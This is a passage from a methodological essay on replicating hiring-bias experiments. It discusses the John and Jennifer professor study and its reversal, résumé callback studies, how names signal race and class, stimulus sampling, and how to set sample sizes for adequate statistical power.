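| Payment | $25 | $30 in two samples, nothing in the third | Compare the paid and unpaid samples |
| Fields | Biology, chemistry, physics | The same in one experiment; technology, engineering and mathematics in the other two | Look at the first experiment alone |
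| Universities | Six | 55 | Estimate how much the preference varies among the 55 |
| Period | Published in 2012 | About a decade later | None within the design |
| Fame of the experiment | Unknown to participants | Widely cited and reported | Ask participants what they thought the study was about |

If a team writes the table before collecting data, it can still add any missing checks. For example, Honeycutt and colleagues varied payment between samples, so any difference between paid and unpaid professors could also have come from something else about those samples. Offering payment to a random subset of one sample would have given a cleaner comparison. But all three samples showed much the same pattern, so payment probably made little difference.

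A team also has to plan checks on participants' attention from the start, because people who barely read the application will show no bias, whatever they believe. *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence* describes experiments that found no bias when they repeated a study of how people judge research on gender bias. The replicators could answer the objection that participants had not paid attention, because participants had consistently rated some research abstracts higher than others, and most had passed a comprehension test in the last experiment.

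### Predictions from people who disagree

Honeycutt and colleagues also set up their project as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree about a question design and run a study together. Jussim and Lewis had once taken opposite sides in a public debate on whether implicit bias is real and important. Each of the four researchers predicted a range for the result. Careem expected the preference for John to replicate, probably at a somewhat smaller size. Lewis expected a much smaller preference for John and included zero in the range. Honeycutt expected the finding not to replicate and allowed for a small bias in either direction. Jussim's range ran from a small bias against men to a moderate one against women.

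The arrangement has two main advantages. Before the study is run, each side looks for assumptions in the design that would favour the other's view. Once the results are in, someone who expected a different answer has to agree to the wording of the conclusions. This can lead people to sign findings that don't suit their usual argument. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* summarises an adversarial review by Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams. Ceci and Williams have long argued that women have an advantage in academic hiring, but the review concluded that women academics get lower teaching ratings than equally effective men.

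The collaboration on the John and Jennifer experiment was only mildly adversarial. Jussim describes himself and Lewis as on "semi-opposite sides", two of the four authors were his graduate students at the time, and nobody from the original team took part. The predicted ranges were also too wide to be very informative. A small preference for Jennifer fell inside both Honeycutt's range and Jussim's, and Jussim's covered most of the results anyone might have thought likely. Only Careem's prediction was plainly wrong.

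Probabilities would have been more informative. Suppose one author gives a 70% chance to a significant preference for John and another gives 20%. If no such preference appears, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.04, so the author who gave 20% made the better forecast. A single result cannot settle whose view of the field is better, but forecasts across several replications could.

### Review before the data exist

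The team first sent its proposal to *Nature*, which rejected it in 2019. By Jussim's account, one reviewer pointed out that with a single pair of names, the study could not separate the effect of gender from that of anything else that distinguishes John from Jennifer, and suggested using several pairs. Another wanted a theoretical reason for extending the study to engineering and mathematics. Jussim answered that a study with different names would not have been a close replication.

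One pair of names is a weak basis for a claim about women in general, but the original claim has the same weakness, and if a replication with new names fails, the names could be the reason. A team with enough participants can give some of them the original pair and others a new set. It can then compare the first group's results with the original study and use the second group to check whether the result depends on the names John and Jennifer.

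*Meta-Psychology* later accepted the plan, and was then bound to publish the result whichever name the professors preferred.

### Explaining the reversal

By Jussim's count, about 1,100 professors took part across the three experiments, though the number varied between analyses because some answers were missing. With that many people, the standard error of a standardised difference is about 0.06, so the pooled data could detect a difference of 0.12, while the original experiment could detect only differences of about 0.35 or more. Honeycutt and colleagues report biases in favour of the female applicant in all three experiments, including the one confined to biology, chemistry and physics, so the additional fields do not explain the result.

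Jussim suspects that the original finding was a false positive, meaning a significant result with no real effect behind it, and stresses the small sample of 127. But a small sample alone doesn't explain the finding well, because the hireability difference was 4.2 standard errors from zero. If professors had no preference, a gap that large in either direction would turn up about once in 20,000 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.1. The winner's curse could easily have inflated the effect, but it would not produce a result like this one if professors truly preferred Jennifer.

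If the original result was wrong, something besides ordinary sampling error probably contributed. The original team had not preregistered its analysis, so it may have made choices that favoured a difference, or some unnoticed feature of the procedure may have created one. The agreement between the four outcomes is less reassuring than it seems, because the same 127 people gave all four answers at one sitting. Jussim says he has no reason to think anyone made up data, and he says the article described its main results accurately. His posts include no response to the replication from Moss-Racusin or her co-authors.

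Another possibility is that professors favoured men around 2012 and women ten years later, after a decade of discussion about women in science to which the original article contributed. The replication cannot distinguish this from an error in the original, since both would produce the same data today. Evidence from outside the experiment is needed, and it is mixed. Jussim's *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* cites National Research Council figures on hiring at 89 research universities between 1995 and 2003. Women made up 26% of applicants for posts in biology and received 34% of the offers, which gives little reason to think the profession was biased against women until recently.

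However, the disparity in those figures may not reflect bias, because the women who applied may have been stronger candidates on average. An article in The Conversation raises the same possibility about a 1990s hiring audit, in which the women may have given better talks or published more. Experiments also do not show a clear change over time in which sex is favoured. In the experiments Jussim lists, psychology professors in 1999 favoured a man for a junior post but favoured neither sex for a senior one. In 2020, after the supposed change, physics professors favoured men for a postdoctoral job, while biology professors showed no preference.

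Norms may also be changing again. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, discusses an experiment by Wu and Dasgupta in which STEM professors rated women's records higher. He guesses that professors would still do this after the changes in US government rules since 2025, because their attitudes have probably not shifted, but he calls this an empirical question.

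The wider set of universities is a weaker explanation. Professors at the original six would have had to differ enormously from those at similar institutions, strongly preferring John while the average professor in the country slightly preferred Jennifer. The replication had about 20 participants per university, too few to measure bias at any one of them, but a pooled analysis could roughly estimate how much universities vary. If they vary little, this explanation fails. A direct test would require returning to the original six, which only the original authors can identify.

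Professors may also have recognised the experiment. Other works had cited it more than 4,500 times by June 2025, and a scientist who knew about it might rate Jennifer generously. The replicators asked participants what they thought the study was about, and coders scored the answers for suspicion. Suspicion was unrelated to bias in 10 of 12 tests and weakly related in the other two, and professors preferred Jennifer whether or not they were suspicious. This check is imperfect because people do not always admit that they have guessed a study's purpose. But recognition would have had to be very common to produce the reversal alone. If professors who did not recognise the experiment still preferred John by 0.75, and those who did preferred Jennifer by just as much, over half of the sample would have had to recognise it for Jennifer to be rated higher on average.

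Low participation is a related concern. About 23% of invited professors joined the original study and about 10% joined the replication. Random assignment keeps the comparison between John and Jennifer fair within each sample, but the two samples may contain different sorts of people. Jussim notes that both samples were demographically similar to professors nationally, but this helps only if willingness to take part has little to do with views on gender.

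The design can therefore rule out the fields as an explanation, and it makes payment and recognition unlikely to be the full explanation. The main remaining explanations are an error in 2012 and a real change since then. Repeating the experiment every few years with both the original materials and new ones would show how quickly such preferences change, though it could not recover the comparison missing from 2012.

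### Experiments on hiring professors

Long before the replication, people contrasted the original result with another one. Williams and Ceci's *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women on STEM tenure track* (2015) reported five experiments in which professors judged hypothetical applicants for assistant professorships. According to Jussim's summary, 871 faculty took part and ranked a woman first about twice as often as an identically qualified man. Male economists were an exception. Williams told the news site Inside Higher Ed that the preference "seemed too large to be believed" while the replies were coming in, The Scientist reported.

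Williams and Ceci changed the job, the quality of the applicants and the form of the judgement. They did not attempt a replication, although people often cite the two studies as if one must refute the other. Ranking can also make a slight preference look large. A professor who thinks two applicants are almost equal still has to put one first, so a 2-to-1 split might reflect a strong preference or a very weak one that many people share. The split therefore cannot be compared directly with a standardised difference of 0.75.

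Before the replication, a reader could accept both older results, because professors might doubt a middling woman who applied to manage a laboratory but welcome an excellent one who applied for a professorship. The three new experiments used the middling application and the laboratory job, and professors still favoured the woman. The difference in applicants and jobs therefore no longer seems a good explanation for the conflicting results, unless professors' attitudes changed in the meantime.

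Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, argue that women have an advantage over equally accomplished men in academic hiring, including in many European countries. Jussim supports a similar view with a count of ten experiments on faculty. Three, with 616 participants, found more bias against women, and seven, with 14,975, found more against men. The second total is too high because it includes 9,054 for a German study that Solga (2025), in *Gender biases in assistant professor recruitment*, describes as a survey of 1,857 professors. The larger number presumably counts their ratings. With that correction, the seven studies have about 7,800 participants, still far more than the other three. But most of the seven concern professorships, some outside the United States, and they do not show what went wrong, if anything did, when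 127 scientists read about John and Jennifer.

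## Choosing the names, faces and case files that signal group membership

The professors in Moss-Racusin and colleagues' experiment judged an application from John or from Jennifer, but people cite the result as a finding about men and women. Most experiments on bias involve the same generalisation, from participants' responses to a particular name, photograph or case file (researchers call these stimuli) to a claim about a group.

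A name, face or case file can be a poor signal of group membership in two ways. Participants may miss the signal, as when an employer reads the name Bria and doesn't picture a Black applicant, and the experiment will then understate any bias. Or participants may also infer something else, such as social class, and the researchers may attribute to race a response that class produced. A replication with new names can change both how strongly the names signal race and what else they suggest.

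### A larger résumé study that found no gap

*The value of postsecondary credentials in the labor market* (Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on what employers think of degrees from for-profit colleges. The researchers sent fictitious résumés to business and health vacancies on a large online job board and randomly varied the college. A business degree from a for-profit online college was 22% less likely to bring a callback than one from a nonselective public college. The researchers also varied the applicants' names, so the study can serve as a test of Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding.

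Simonsohn calculated the racial gap from the posted data. The team had sent 10,484 résumés, more than twice as many as in the older experiment. White applicants were 0.4 percentage points less likely to get a callback than Black and Hispanic applicants (p = 0.44). The confidence interval, which is a 90% interval judging by its width, ran from 1.3 points against white applicants to 0.5 points in their favour. In jobs that did not require a degree, the kind Bertrand and Mullainathan had studied, white men were 4 points less likely to get a callback. In jobs that required one, the estimate was 1.5 points against white applicants, but the interval reached 2.5 points in their favour.

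The article gives no separate results for Black and Hispanic applicants. When Simonsohn asked about this, Deming explained that a fault in the team's program had made the two kinds of résumé impossible to tell apart. The article does not mention the fault. Without separate results, employers could have disfavoured Black applicants and favoured Hispanic ones, with the two effects cancelling out.

A large Black disadvantage could be cancelled out only by a large Hispanic advantage. Suppose half of the combined group was Black. If Black applicants were 3.2 points behind white applicants, as in the original study, Hispanic applicants would have to be 4.0 points ahead of white applicants. With an overall callback rate of about 8%, that would be a very strong preference. A Black disadvantage of one point would need a Hispanic advantage of only 1.8 points, which is easier to believe. The fault therefore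 makes it hard to rule out a small gap, but it is an unlikely explanation for why a large one disappeared.

### Class or race

Simonsohn looked at the names instead. The older study's Black names, including Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal, struck Simonsohn as lower class than white names such as Greg and Matthew, but the newer study's Black names, such as Malik, Darius and Andre, did not. To check this, Simonsohn asked 202 Mechanical Turk workers to compare a Black name from one study with a Black name from the other. Their answers supported the impression more strongly than Simonsohn had expected.

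Another explanation was that employers had not recognised the new names as Black. In a second survey, 201 workers judged the race and gender of names from both studies. They identified the new Black names as Black somewhat less often than the old ones, but far more often than the comparison names. On that evidence, weaker recognition should have shrunk the gap a little but not eliminated it.

The class explanation is tentative, as Simonsohn said. The first survey compared Black names only with each other, because Simonsohn expected people to be reluctant to rate white names above Black ones, so it can't establish whether the new study's Black and white names were equal in class. The two experiments also differed in the jobs, the dates and how applications reached employers. Three other résumé studies had replicated the original gap, but they don't count against the class explanation, because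 their Black names, such as Latoya, Tanisha and DeShawn, also seem lower class to Simonsohn.

A second study seemed to support the class explanation. In *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants* (2016), Darolia, Koedel and colleagues sent nearly 9,000 résumés to employers in seven US cities, using names they thought conveyed race and gender without strongly hinting at class. They found little evidence that employers preferred any group.

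Gaddis (2017) points out in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that Darolia and colleagues avoided hinting at class by signalling a Black applicant with an ordinary first name and a surname common among Black Americans. Gaddis tested such combinations in a large survey, and 68% of respondents took the person to be white. If at most 32% of employers noticed the signal, a true gap of 3.2 points would shrink to about one point. With 3,000 résumés per group and a callback rate of 8%, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the study would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap. Darolia and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against racial bias among employers who know an applicant's race.

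In another résumé study from the same period, *An Examination of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2014) did find a gap. They sent over 9,000 résumés from fictitious recent graduates, and Black applicants received about 14% fewer interview requests. Every applicant had a degree, so employers had direct evidence of education and less reason to guess at class from a name. This is some evidence that class doesn't explain the whole gap, though how strong it is depends on whether employers who see a degree still infer class from the name.

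### What people read in a name

For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that the names they chose signalled the intended group. Gaddis found 89 correspondence studies since 1970 that used names to signal race. In 37.5% of them, the researchers had reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list in a popular book. Researchers had tested beforehand how people perceived the names in only 17.5% of the 89 studies.

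Gaddis asked 7,881 Mechanical Turk workers to write down the race or ethnicity they associated with names. The first names came mainly from New York State birth records. Some respondents saw only a first name, and others saw a first name with a surname. The table gives the percentage who named the intended race.

| First name | No surname | Surname common among Black Americans | Surname common among white Americans |
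|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from Black mothers | 75.0% | 82.5% | 66.5% |
| Mostly from white mothers | 87.3% | 67.9% | 92.4% |

Recognition varied widely between names. With a matching surname, more than 95% of respondents recognised DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% recognised Bria, Sade or Lyric. Respondents correctly identified 92% of the Black names typically chosen by mothers with the least education, but only 60% of those typically chosen by mothers with the most. About 92% of the mothers who choose DaQuan are Black, as are about 92% of those who choose Jabari, but 13% of the DaQuan mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of the Jabari mothers.

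A researcher who wants Black names without a lower-class association will therefore tend to choose names that signal race less clearly. This makes the conflicting résumé studies hard to interpret. If a gap disappears with higher-class names, employers may have been reacting to class, or fewer of them may have noticed race. Even the clearest names represent a minority of Black people. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers used more than white mothers did.

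In *Signaling Class*, Gaddis (2023) measured the perceived class of 636 full names directly, using 82,321 judgements from 7,695 people. The social background of the families who typically use a name had a large effect on the perceived class of Black names but a small effect for white names. A replicator who swaps one set of Black names for another can therefore unintentionally change the class signal substantially.

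Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, combined five samples with 11,530 respondents in total. People expected those with white and Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. In three of the samples, respondents always had to state the person's race first, which could have prompted stereotypes about income. But a sample that answered only a question about class gave a similar ranking. (That sample came from the same platform and the same twelve months as Gaddis's 2017 survey, so the two articles are not fully independent evidence.)

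In the fifth sample, Crabtree and colleagues told 1,858 people what diploma or degree the named person had. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names when both had a high school diploma or both had a state university degree. An Ivy League degree narrowed the difference considerably but did not remove it. The Black graduates in Nunley and colleagues' study may therefore still have seemed lower class than the white graduates.

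A name can suggest more than class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published a database with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. Ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. Researchers can look up most common names in the database before running a study, and readers can use it to examine the names used in older studies.

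### Whether people act on the class signal

Respondents to these surveys had to think about what a name suggests, which a busy employer may never do. Crabtree and colleagues make this point and acknowledge earlier evidence that people may not act on the class a name suggests. Part of that evidence is a reanalysis of 6,951 emails that US state legislators received in 2010 from invented constituents with 123 different names. The analysts used voter files to find the typical income, education, turnout and party of real people with each first name. Within each racial group, none of these traits predicted which names got replies. White legislators still replied less often to Black and Latino names after the analysts adjusted for these traits.

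Each group had only 35 to 46 names, though, so a correlation had to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant. The correlation between race and replies was only 0.33, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect of class. The analysts also measured the actual characteristics of people with these names, but a legislator can respond only to what a name brings to mind.

Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, measured perceptions instead and ran a new email experiment with state legislators. They found that low perceived status was related to reply rates, both between and within racial groups. Their measure suited the question better, but according to Crabtree and colleagues they tested only 12 names, four per group, and four is very few for a comparison within a group. Neither study settles the question, and legislators may care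 about different things than employers do.

How a decision-maker judges an applicant's class also matters. An employer may conclude that Jamal is Black and therefore assume that he is poor. His perceived race then causes the difference in treatment, so it counts as racial bias in the sense used here. Another employer may associate the name Jamal itself with poverty but treat a Black applicant called Malik no worse than a white one, which is a bias against certain names or a certain class. Comparing callbacks for names that are equally recognisable as Black but associated with different classes would help to separate the two, though it needs enough résumés for each name.

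### Why a few names are not enough

Each name has its own associations besides social class, and a study that uses only one or two names per group cannot average them out. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that when one person represents each group, the effective sample size is one, however many participants take part.

Some experiments on child witnesses had found that mock jurors trusted children less than adults, some had found no difference, and some had found that jurors trusted children more. Most had used one child and one adult reading the same script. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and seven jurors rated each witness. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance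 of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results may have conflicted simply because each team compared a different child with a different adult.

Wells and Windschitl also found that psychology students and faculty tended to overlook this problem in a description of a study unless something made it obvious. One way to make it obvious is to name the individuals instead of the groups, so that "people trust men more" becomes "people trusted Frank more than Judy".

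Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for the uncertainty that stimuli add. Take a vignette experiment in which each participant rates one application under one name. Let N be the number of participants and K the number of names, half of each for each group. W is the variance of ratings among people who see the same name, and S is the variance between the true average ratings of names within a group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

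2√( W/N + S/K ).

More participants reduce the first term but not the second. If names account for 2% of the variance in ratings (S = 0.02 and W = 0.98), the standard errors, in standardised units, are as follows:

| Participants | 2 names per group | 10 names per group | 40 names per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.173 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.148 | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.143 | 0.066 | 0.037 |
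| No limit | 0.141 | 0.063 | 0.032 |

In a study with 400 participants and two names per group, increasing the number of names to ten per group reduces the standard error by 32%, while keeping two names and increasing the number of participants to 10,000 reduces it by 17%.

A proper test also has to estimate S from the names, and four names give a very rough estimate, which raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 4.3. If the true difference is 0.2, a study with two names per group has about a 14% chance of detecting it, even with unlimited participants. With ten names per group and 2,000 participants, the chance is about 69%, and with forty names per group it is about 95%.

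Many researchers avoid this penalty by ignoring the names and treating every participant as an independent test of the group, which produces false positives. Even if there is no bias on average across all the names they might have used, researchers who ignore names will get a significant difference about 26% of the time with two names per group and 400 participants, and about 56% of the time with 2,000 participants. The error can go in either direction, so one team may report bias against women and another bias against men. Both results would probably replicate with the same names but not with new ones. The same three researchers had warned of this problem in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), and they suspect it explains many failed replications.

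The 2% figure is only an illustration, and the right value will vary. It is probably higher for faces. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces, and differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance. If differences between faces account for 30% of the variance and a study uses eight faces, the chance of detecting even a difference of 0.5 can't rise above about 20%.

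A researcher can remove much of this variation by using the same stimulus for both groups. If each case file goes out half the time under a white name and half the time under a Black one, differences in the quality of the files cancel out. The difference in how the two groups are judged can still vary from file to file, so it helps to use several files. Similarly, software can alter one photograph towards a typical white or a typical Black face, but the altered pictures may look less like real people and so provide weaker evidence about reactions to natural faces. Researchers can't do the same with names, because they have to replace a name such as Jamal with a different one to signal a different group.

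*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) disagrees with the emphasis on the number of stimuli. It argues that five to ten are often plenty if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations, and that researchers should show the result for each stimulus as well as the average. In one example, 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in open or closed poses. They chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other, and the original researchers concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners. But pose made a significant difference for about half of the Black partners when each was analysed individually. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an open one. The average difference was near zero because effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Simonsohn could not investigate why the directions differed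 because the original researchers did not share the photographs.

A claim about a whole group needs many names, and they must be carefully chosen. Simonsohn is right that adding names does not fix a poor choice of names. If every Black name on a list sounds lower class than every white one, using forty names per group will give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of race and class. Researchers who choose carefully still need many names, because they can match names only on the characteristics they think to measure.

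### Pretesting and choosing the stimuli

The team should first decide whether class is part of its claim. If the question is how employers treat people with distinctively Black names, the team should leave the names' class associations in, because they are part of what those people face. If the question is about race among people of the same class, the team has to match the names on class or vary class separately, for instance through addresses or schools. Crabtree and colleagues consider either choice defensible, as long as researchers say which they made.

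The next step is to compile a long list of names by a written rule, such as taking every first name above a certain frequency in the birth records for the applicants' supposed year of birth and pairing it with surnames common in the same group. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, sets out a systematic way to do this that another team could repeat. A written rule keeps researchers from choosing, even unintentionally, names that favour the result they expect. The team can then use Elder and Hayes's ratings to eliminate unsuitable names before paying for new ratings.

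People similar to the eventual participants should then rate the remaining names. One group can write down the race they associate with each name, and a different group can judge class and age, so that the question about race doesn't influence the other answers. About 140 raters per name are enough to estimate a recognition rate of 90% to within 5 points. With 80 names and each person rating 16, each group needs 700 people.

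A recognition rate of 90% is a reasonable minimum. In Gaddis's survey, 30 of the 80 Black names and 67 of the 80 white names exceeded it when paired with a matching surname. If the team is matching on class, it can then choose the Black and white names whose average class ratings are closest. Some names will look well matched only through sampling error, so a fresh group of raters should check the final list.

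A replication team also has to decide whether to reuse the original names. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new and often larger set, for the same reason that a replication uses new participants. As in the case of John and Jennifer, a team with enough participants can test both the original names and the new ones.

Before the full study, the team should send a small batch of applications to its own addresses and confirm that the data file records the exact name, group and case file for each one. This check would probably have caught the fault in Deming and colleagues' program. The team should also state in the preregistered plan that the main analysis will treat names as a sample, and should publish every stimulus with the number of participants who saw it and the result it produced.

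## Setting the sample size

Once a team has chosen its names or case files, it has to decide how many applications to send or how many people to recruit. If the sample is too small, the replication will probably miss a real effect, and people may then cite the result as evidence of no bias. If it is far too large, the team spends money that could have paid for another replication. In a correspondence study, the extra applications also take up employers' time with applicants who don't exist.

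### Comparing two reply rates

For a test at the 0.05 level to have 90% power, the true gap has to be 3.24 times the standard error. That puts it 1.28 standard errors above the 1.96 threshold for significance, so only 10% of estimates fall short. Putting this requirement into the formula for the standard error of a difference between two rates gives the number of applications per group:

n = 3.24² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

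In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the callback rates were 9.65% and 6.45%. To detect the same gap, a replication needs 10.5 × (0.0872 + 0.0603) / 0.032², or about 1,500 applications per group. To detect half that gap (1.6 points, with rates of 8.85% and 7.25%), it needs about 6,100 per group. The original experiment sent 2,435 per group, so it had only about a 54% chance of detecting a 1.6-point gap.

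Many researchers settle for 80% power, which replaces 3.24 with 2.80 and reduces the 1,500 to about 1,100. This convention sets the accepted risk of a false positive (5%) at a quarter of the accepted risk of missing a real effect (20%) (Wharton business school guidelines, 2021). A miss does more harm than usual in a replication, because readers tend to take it as a refutation, so 90% is a better default.

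The team also has to guess the callback rates, which depend on the job market. Suppose employers now call back half as many applicants in each group, 4.8% and 3.2%. The ratio is still 1.5, but the required number of applications rises to about 3,150 per group, and a team that sent 1,500 per group would have 61% power instead of 90%. The team can guard against this by monitoring the overall callback rate as replies arrive, without separating the groups, and adding applications by a rule written into the plan.

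### Three rules based on the original study

Choosing which effect size to plan for is harder. The 127 professors in Moss-Racusin and colleagues' experiment offered John a higher salary than Jennifer, with a standardised difference of 0.60. The estimate was 3.42 times its standard error, a ratio called the test statistic, or z.

The most common rule is to assume that the original estimate is right and multiply the original sample size by (3.24/z)². That factor is 0.90 here, so 114 people would be enough. The rule is meant to give 90% power, but it usually gives less, partly because of the winner's curse. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, calculated that if original studies have 50% power and only significant ones appear in print, replications planned for 80% power actually have 51%.

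The rule would fall short of its 90% target even if journals published everything. Suppose the true difference is 0.60 and two original studies estimate it at 0.80 and 0.40, so their errors cancel out. A replication planned around 0.80 is too small and has 68% power. One planned around 0.40 is larger than necessary and has nearly 100% power. The average is only 84%, because the larger replication gains less power than the smaller one loses. Vu (2023) proves in *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* that this shortfall occurs for all power targets above about 83%, and that it is worse when the original studies had low power. If they had 33% power, replications planned for 90% succeed only about half the time.

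This affects how to read the large replication projects. In the 2015 psychology project, the replications had about 92% power to detect the original estimates, so 89 of the 97 significant findings should have replicated if those estimates were right. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* reports that 35 did. Vu's model, which assumes that nobody searched for significant results and that effects did not vary between settings, predicts a success rate of 55% for psychology, which accounts for about two thirds of the shortfall. For experimental economics it predicts 60%, and the observed rate was 61%. This match means that a success rate of 61% is not in itself evidence of other problems in economics, though Vu acknowledges that it does not rule them out.

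A second rule is to plan for two thirds of the original estimate. Holzmeister and colleagues did this for their 26 replications, multiplying each original sample by

f = ( 3.24 / (⅔ × z) )²

For the salary difference, f is (3.24/2.28)², or 2.02, so the replication needs about 257 people. That gives it 90% power if the original estimate was one and a half times the true effect. If the true effect is only 45% of the original estimate, the average in their project, power falls to about 59%. The rule works well for findings like those that replicated, whose effects shrank much less.

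The multiplier depends heavily on z, which is subject to sampling error. A study that only just reached significance, with a z of 1.96, needs a replication about six times its size. When z is above 4.86, the formula gives a smaller sample than the original, and in those cases Holzmeister and colleagues kept the original size. For the professors' hireability ratings, which came from the same 127 participants and had a z of 4.22, the formula gives only 169 people. In *The 90x75x50 heuristic* (2016), Simonsohn examined a similar rule, which based the sample size on an effect 75% as large as the original estimate. For an original study with 50 people per group and 50% power, the recommended sample averaged 133 per group but had a standard deviation of 50, purely because of chance variation in the original result.

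Simonsohn's own rule, from *Small telescopes* (2015), avoids that noise by using 2.5 times the original sample, whatever the original estimate was. If the original study had 127 people, the replication needs 318. The rule is meant to ensure that a failed replication can show that any effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. Simonsohn counts an effect as too small if the original study had less than 33% power to detect it.

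With 127 participants in the original study, the limit is a difference of about 0.27. A replication with 318 people has a standard error of about 0.11, so an estimate below about 0.09 is significantly smaller than 0.27 in a one-sided test. If there is no effect, the estimate will fall below 0.09 in nearly 80% of replications. Simonsohn suggests using 3.5 times the original sample (445 people here) to raise that share to nearly 90%.

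| Rule | Participants | What it is meant to secure | Power if the true difference is 0.60 | Power if it is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 114 | Detecting the effect if the original estimate was right | 90% | 37% |
| Two thirds of the estimate | 257 | Detecting the effect if the original was inflated by half | over 99% | 68% |
| 2.5 times the sample | 318 | An informative result if there is no effect | over 99% | 77% |

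The two-thirds rule requires more people than the 2.5 rule when z is below about 3.1, and fewer when it is above. A team that wants both kinds of assurance can calculate both figures and use the larger, though that figure is harder to reach when the original study was big. A repeat of the résumé experiment needs about 3,000 résumés in total if the sample is based on the original estimate, 6,800 under the two-thirds rule and 12,200 under the 2.5 rule. Anderson and co-authors (2017) instead offer free software that adjusts a published estimate for publication bias and uncertainty before calculating the sample size.

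### The smallest effect that would matter

A team can instead choose the smallest effect that would matter to an applicant, which none of these rules takes into account, and recruit enough people to detect it. The salary difference of 0.60 was worth $3,730 a year. A difference of 0.20 would be worth about $1,240, nearly 5% of what the professors offered Jennifer, and most people would care about losing that much. Detecting it with 90% power takes about 1,000 participants, close to the 1,100 or so that *REVERSAL* reports for the three later experiments combined. Detecting an effect half that size, about $620 a year, takes more than 4,000. If one professor in ten agrees to take part, as in those experiments, the team would have to invite over 40,000.

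No calculation can determine the smallest effect that matters, and the people who might set that threshold have different interests. A job applicant may care about a callback gap of one percentage point, which means one fewer reply per hundred applications, while an employer or a regulator may think a gap that small is not worth acting on. A high threshold benefits researchers who expect to find no bias, because a fairly large effect can then pass as negligible. A threshold very close to zero benefits those who expect bias, because no affordable study could show that the effect is smaller. Detecting a gap of one point at callback rates near 8% takes about 15,500 applications per group.

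The people running the study should therefore choose the threshold with researchers who disagree about the likely result and with some of the people the decision affects. The plan should record the figure and the reason for it. Everyone involved should discuss the threshold in dollars or callbacks, since few people have a view on how much a standardised difference of 0.20 matters.

If the team can't afford the sample that the agreed figure requires, it should state the smallest effect it can detect. With 1,000 applications per group and callback rates near 8%, that is a gap of about 3.9 points, so finding no significant gap would provide little evidence about whether the original estimate of 3.2 points was right.

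### Pairs, repeated judgements and firms

These figures assume that every reply or rating comes from a different, unrelated decision-maker, but many correspondence studies send each employer two applications, one from each group. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) warn in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* that power calculations are not straightforward for matched designs with yes-or-no outcomes. The main reason is that the result depends on how strongly an employer's two replies are correlated.

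Sending each employer a pair of applications, one from each group, removes the variation that comes from some employers calling more people than others, because an employer who calls both applicants, or neither, adds nothing to the difference between the groups. If the correlation between an employer's two replies is r, the number of pairs required is roughly the number needed per group without pairing, multiplied by 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.5, a team can detect a gap of 3.2 points with about 770 employers, and it sends 1,540 applications instead of 3,000. However, an employer who receives two similar applications may become suspicious. The team also needs an estimate of r before it can rely on the smaller sample, and the cautious choice is to assume a low one.

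Vignette experiments can reduce the sample even further by asking each participant to judge an applicant from each group. The number of people required is multiplied by (1 − r)/2, where r here is the correlation between one person's two ratings. When r is 0.5, a study can detect a difference of 0.20 with about 250 people, compared with 1,000 if each person judges one applicant. But participants who see both applicants can more easily guess the study's purpose, so a close replication of an experiment that showed each person one applicant should do the same, even though it needs a larger sample. Each additional judgement per person also adds less precision, because people may differ in how biased they are and because a small set of names or files limits precision however many ratings the team collects.

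Sending several applications to each firm can raise the required sample size. Suppose a team sends each firm five applications, all with names from the same group, and replies from the same firm have a correlation of 0.2. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, from about 1,500 per group to about 2,700. The team can avoid most of this increase by sending every firm applications with names from both groups.

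Even then, firms may differ in how they treat the groups. If the true gap varies between firms with a standard deviation of 3 points, a study of 20 firms has a standard error of at least 3/√20, or 0.67 points. Such a study cannot reliably detect an average gap below about 2.2 points across firms in general, even with unlimited applications. Adding firms helps more than sending more applications to the same firms. Lahey and Beasley's technical guide to correspondence studies covers when to allow for clustering in the analysis and includes a checklist for use before sending applications.

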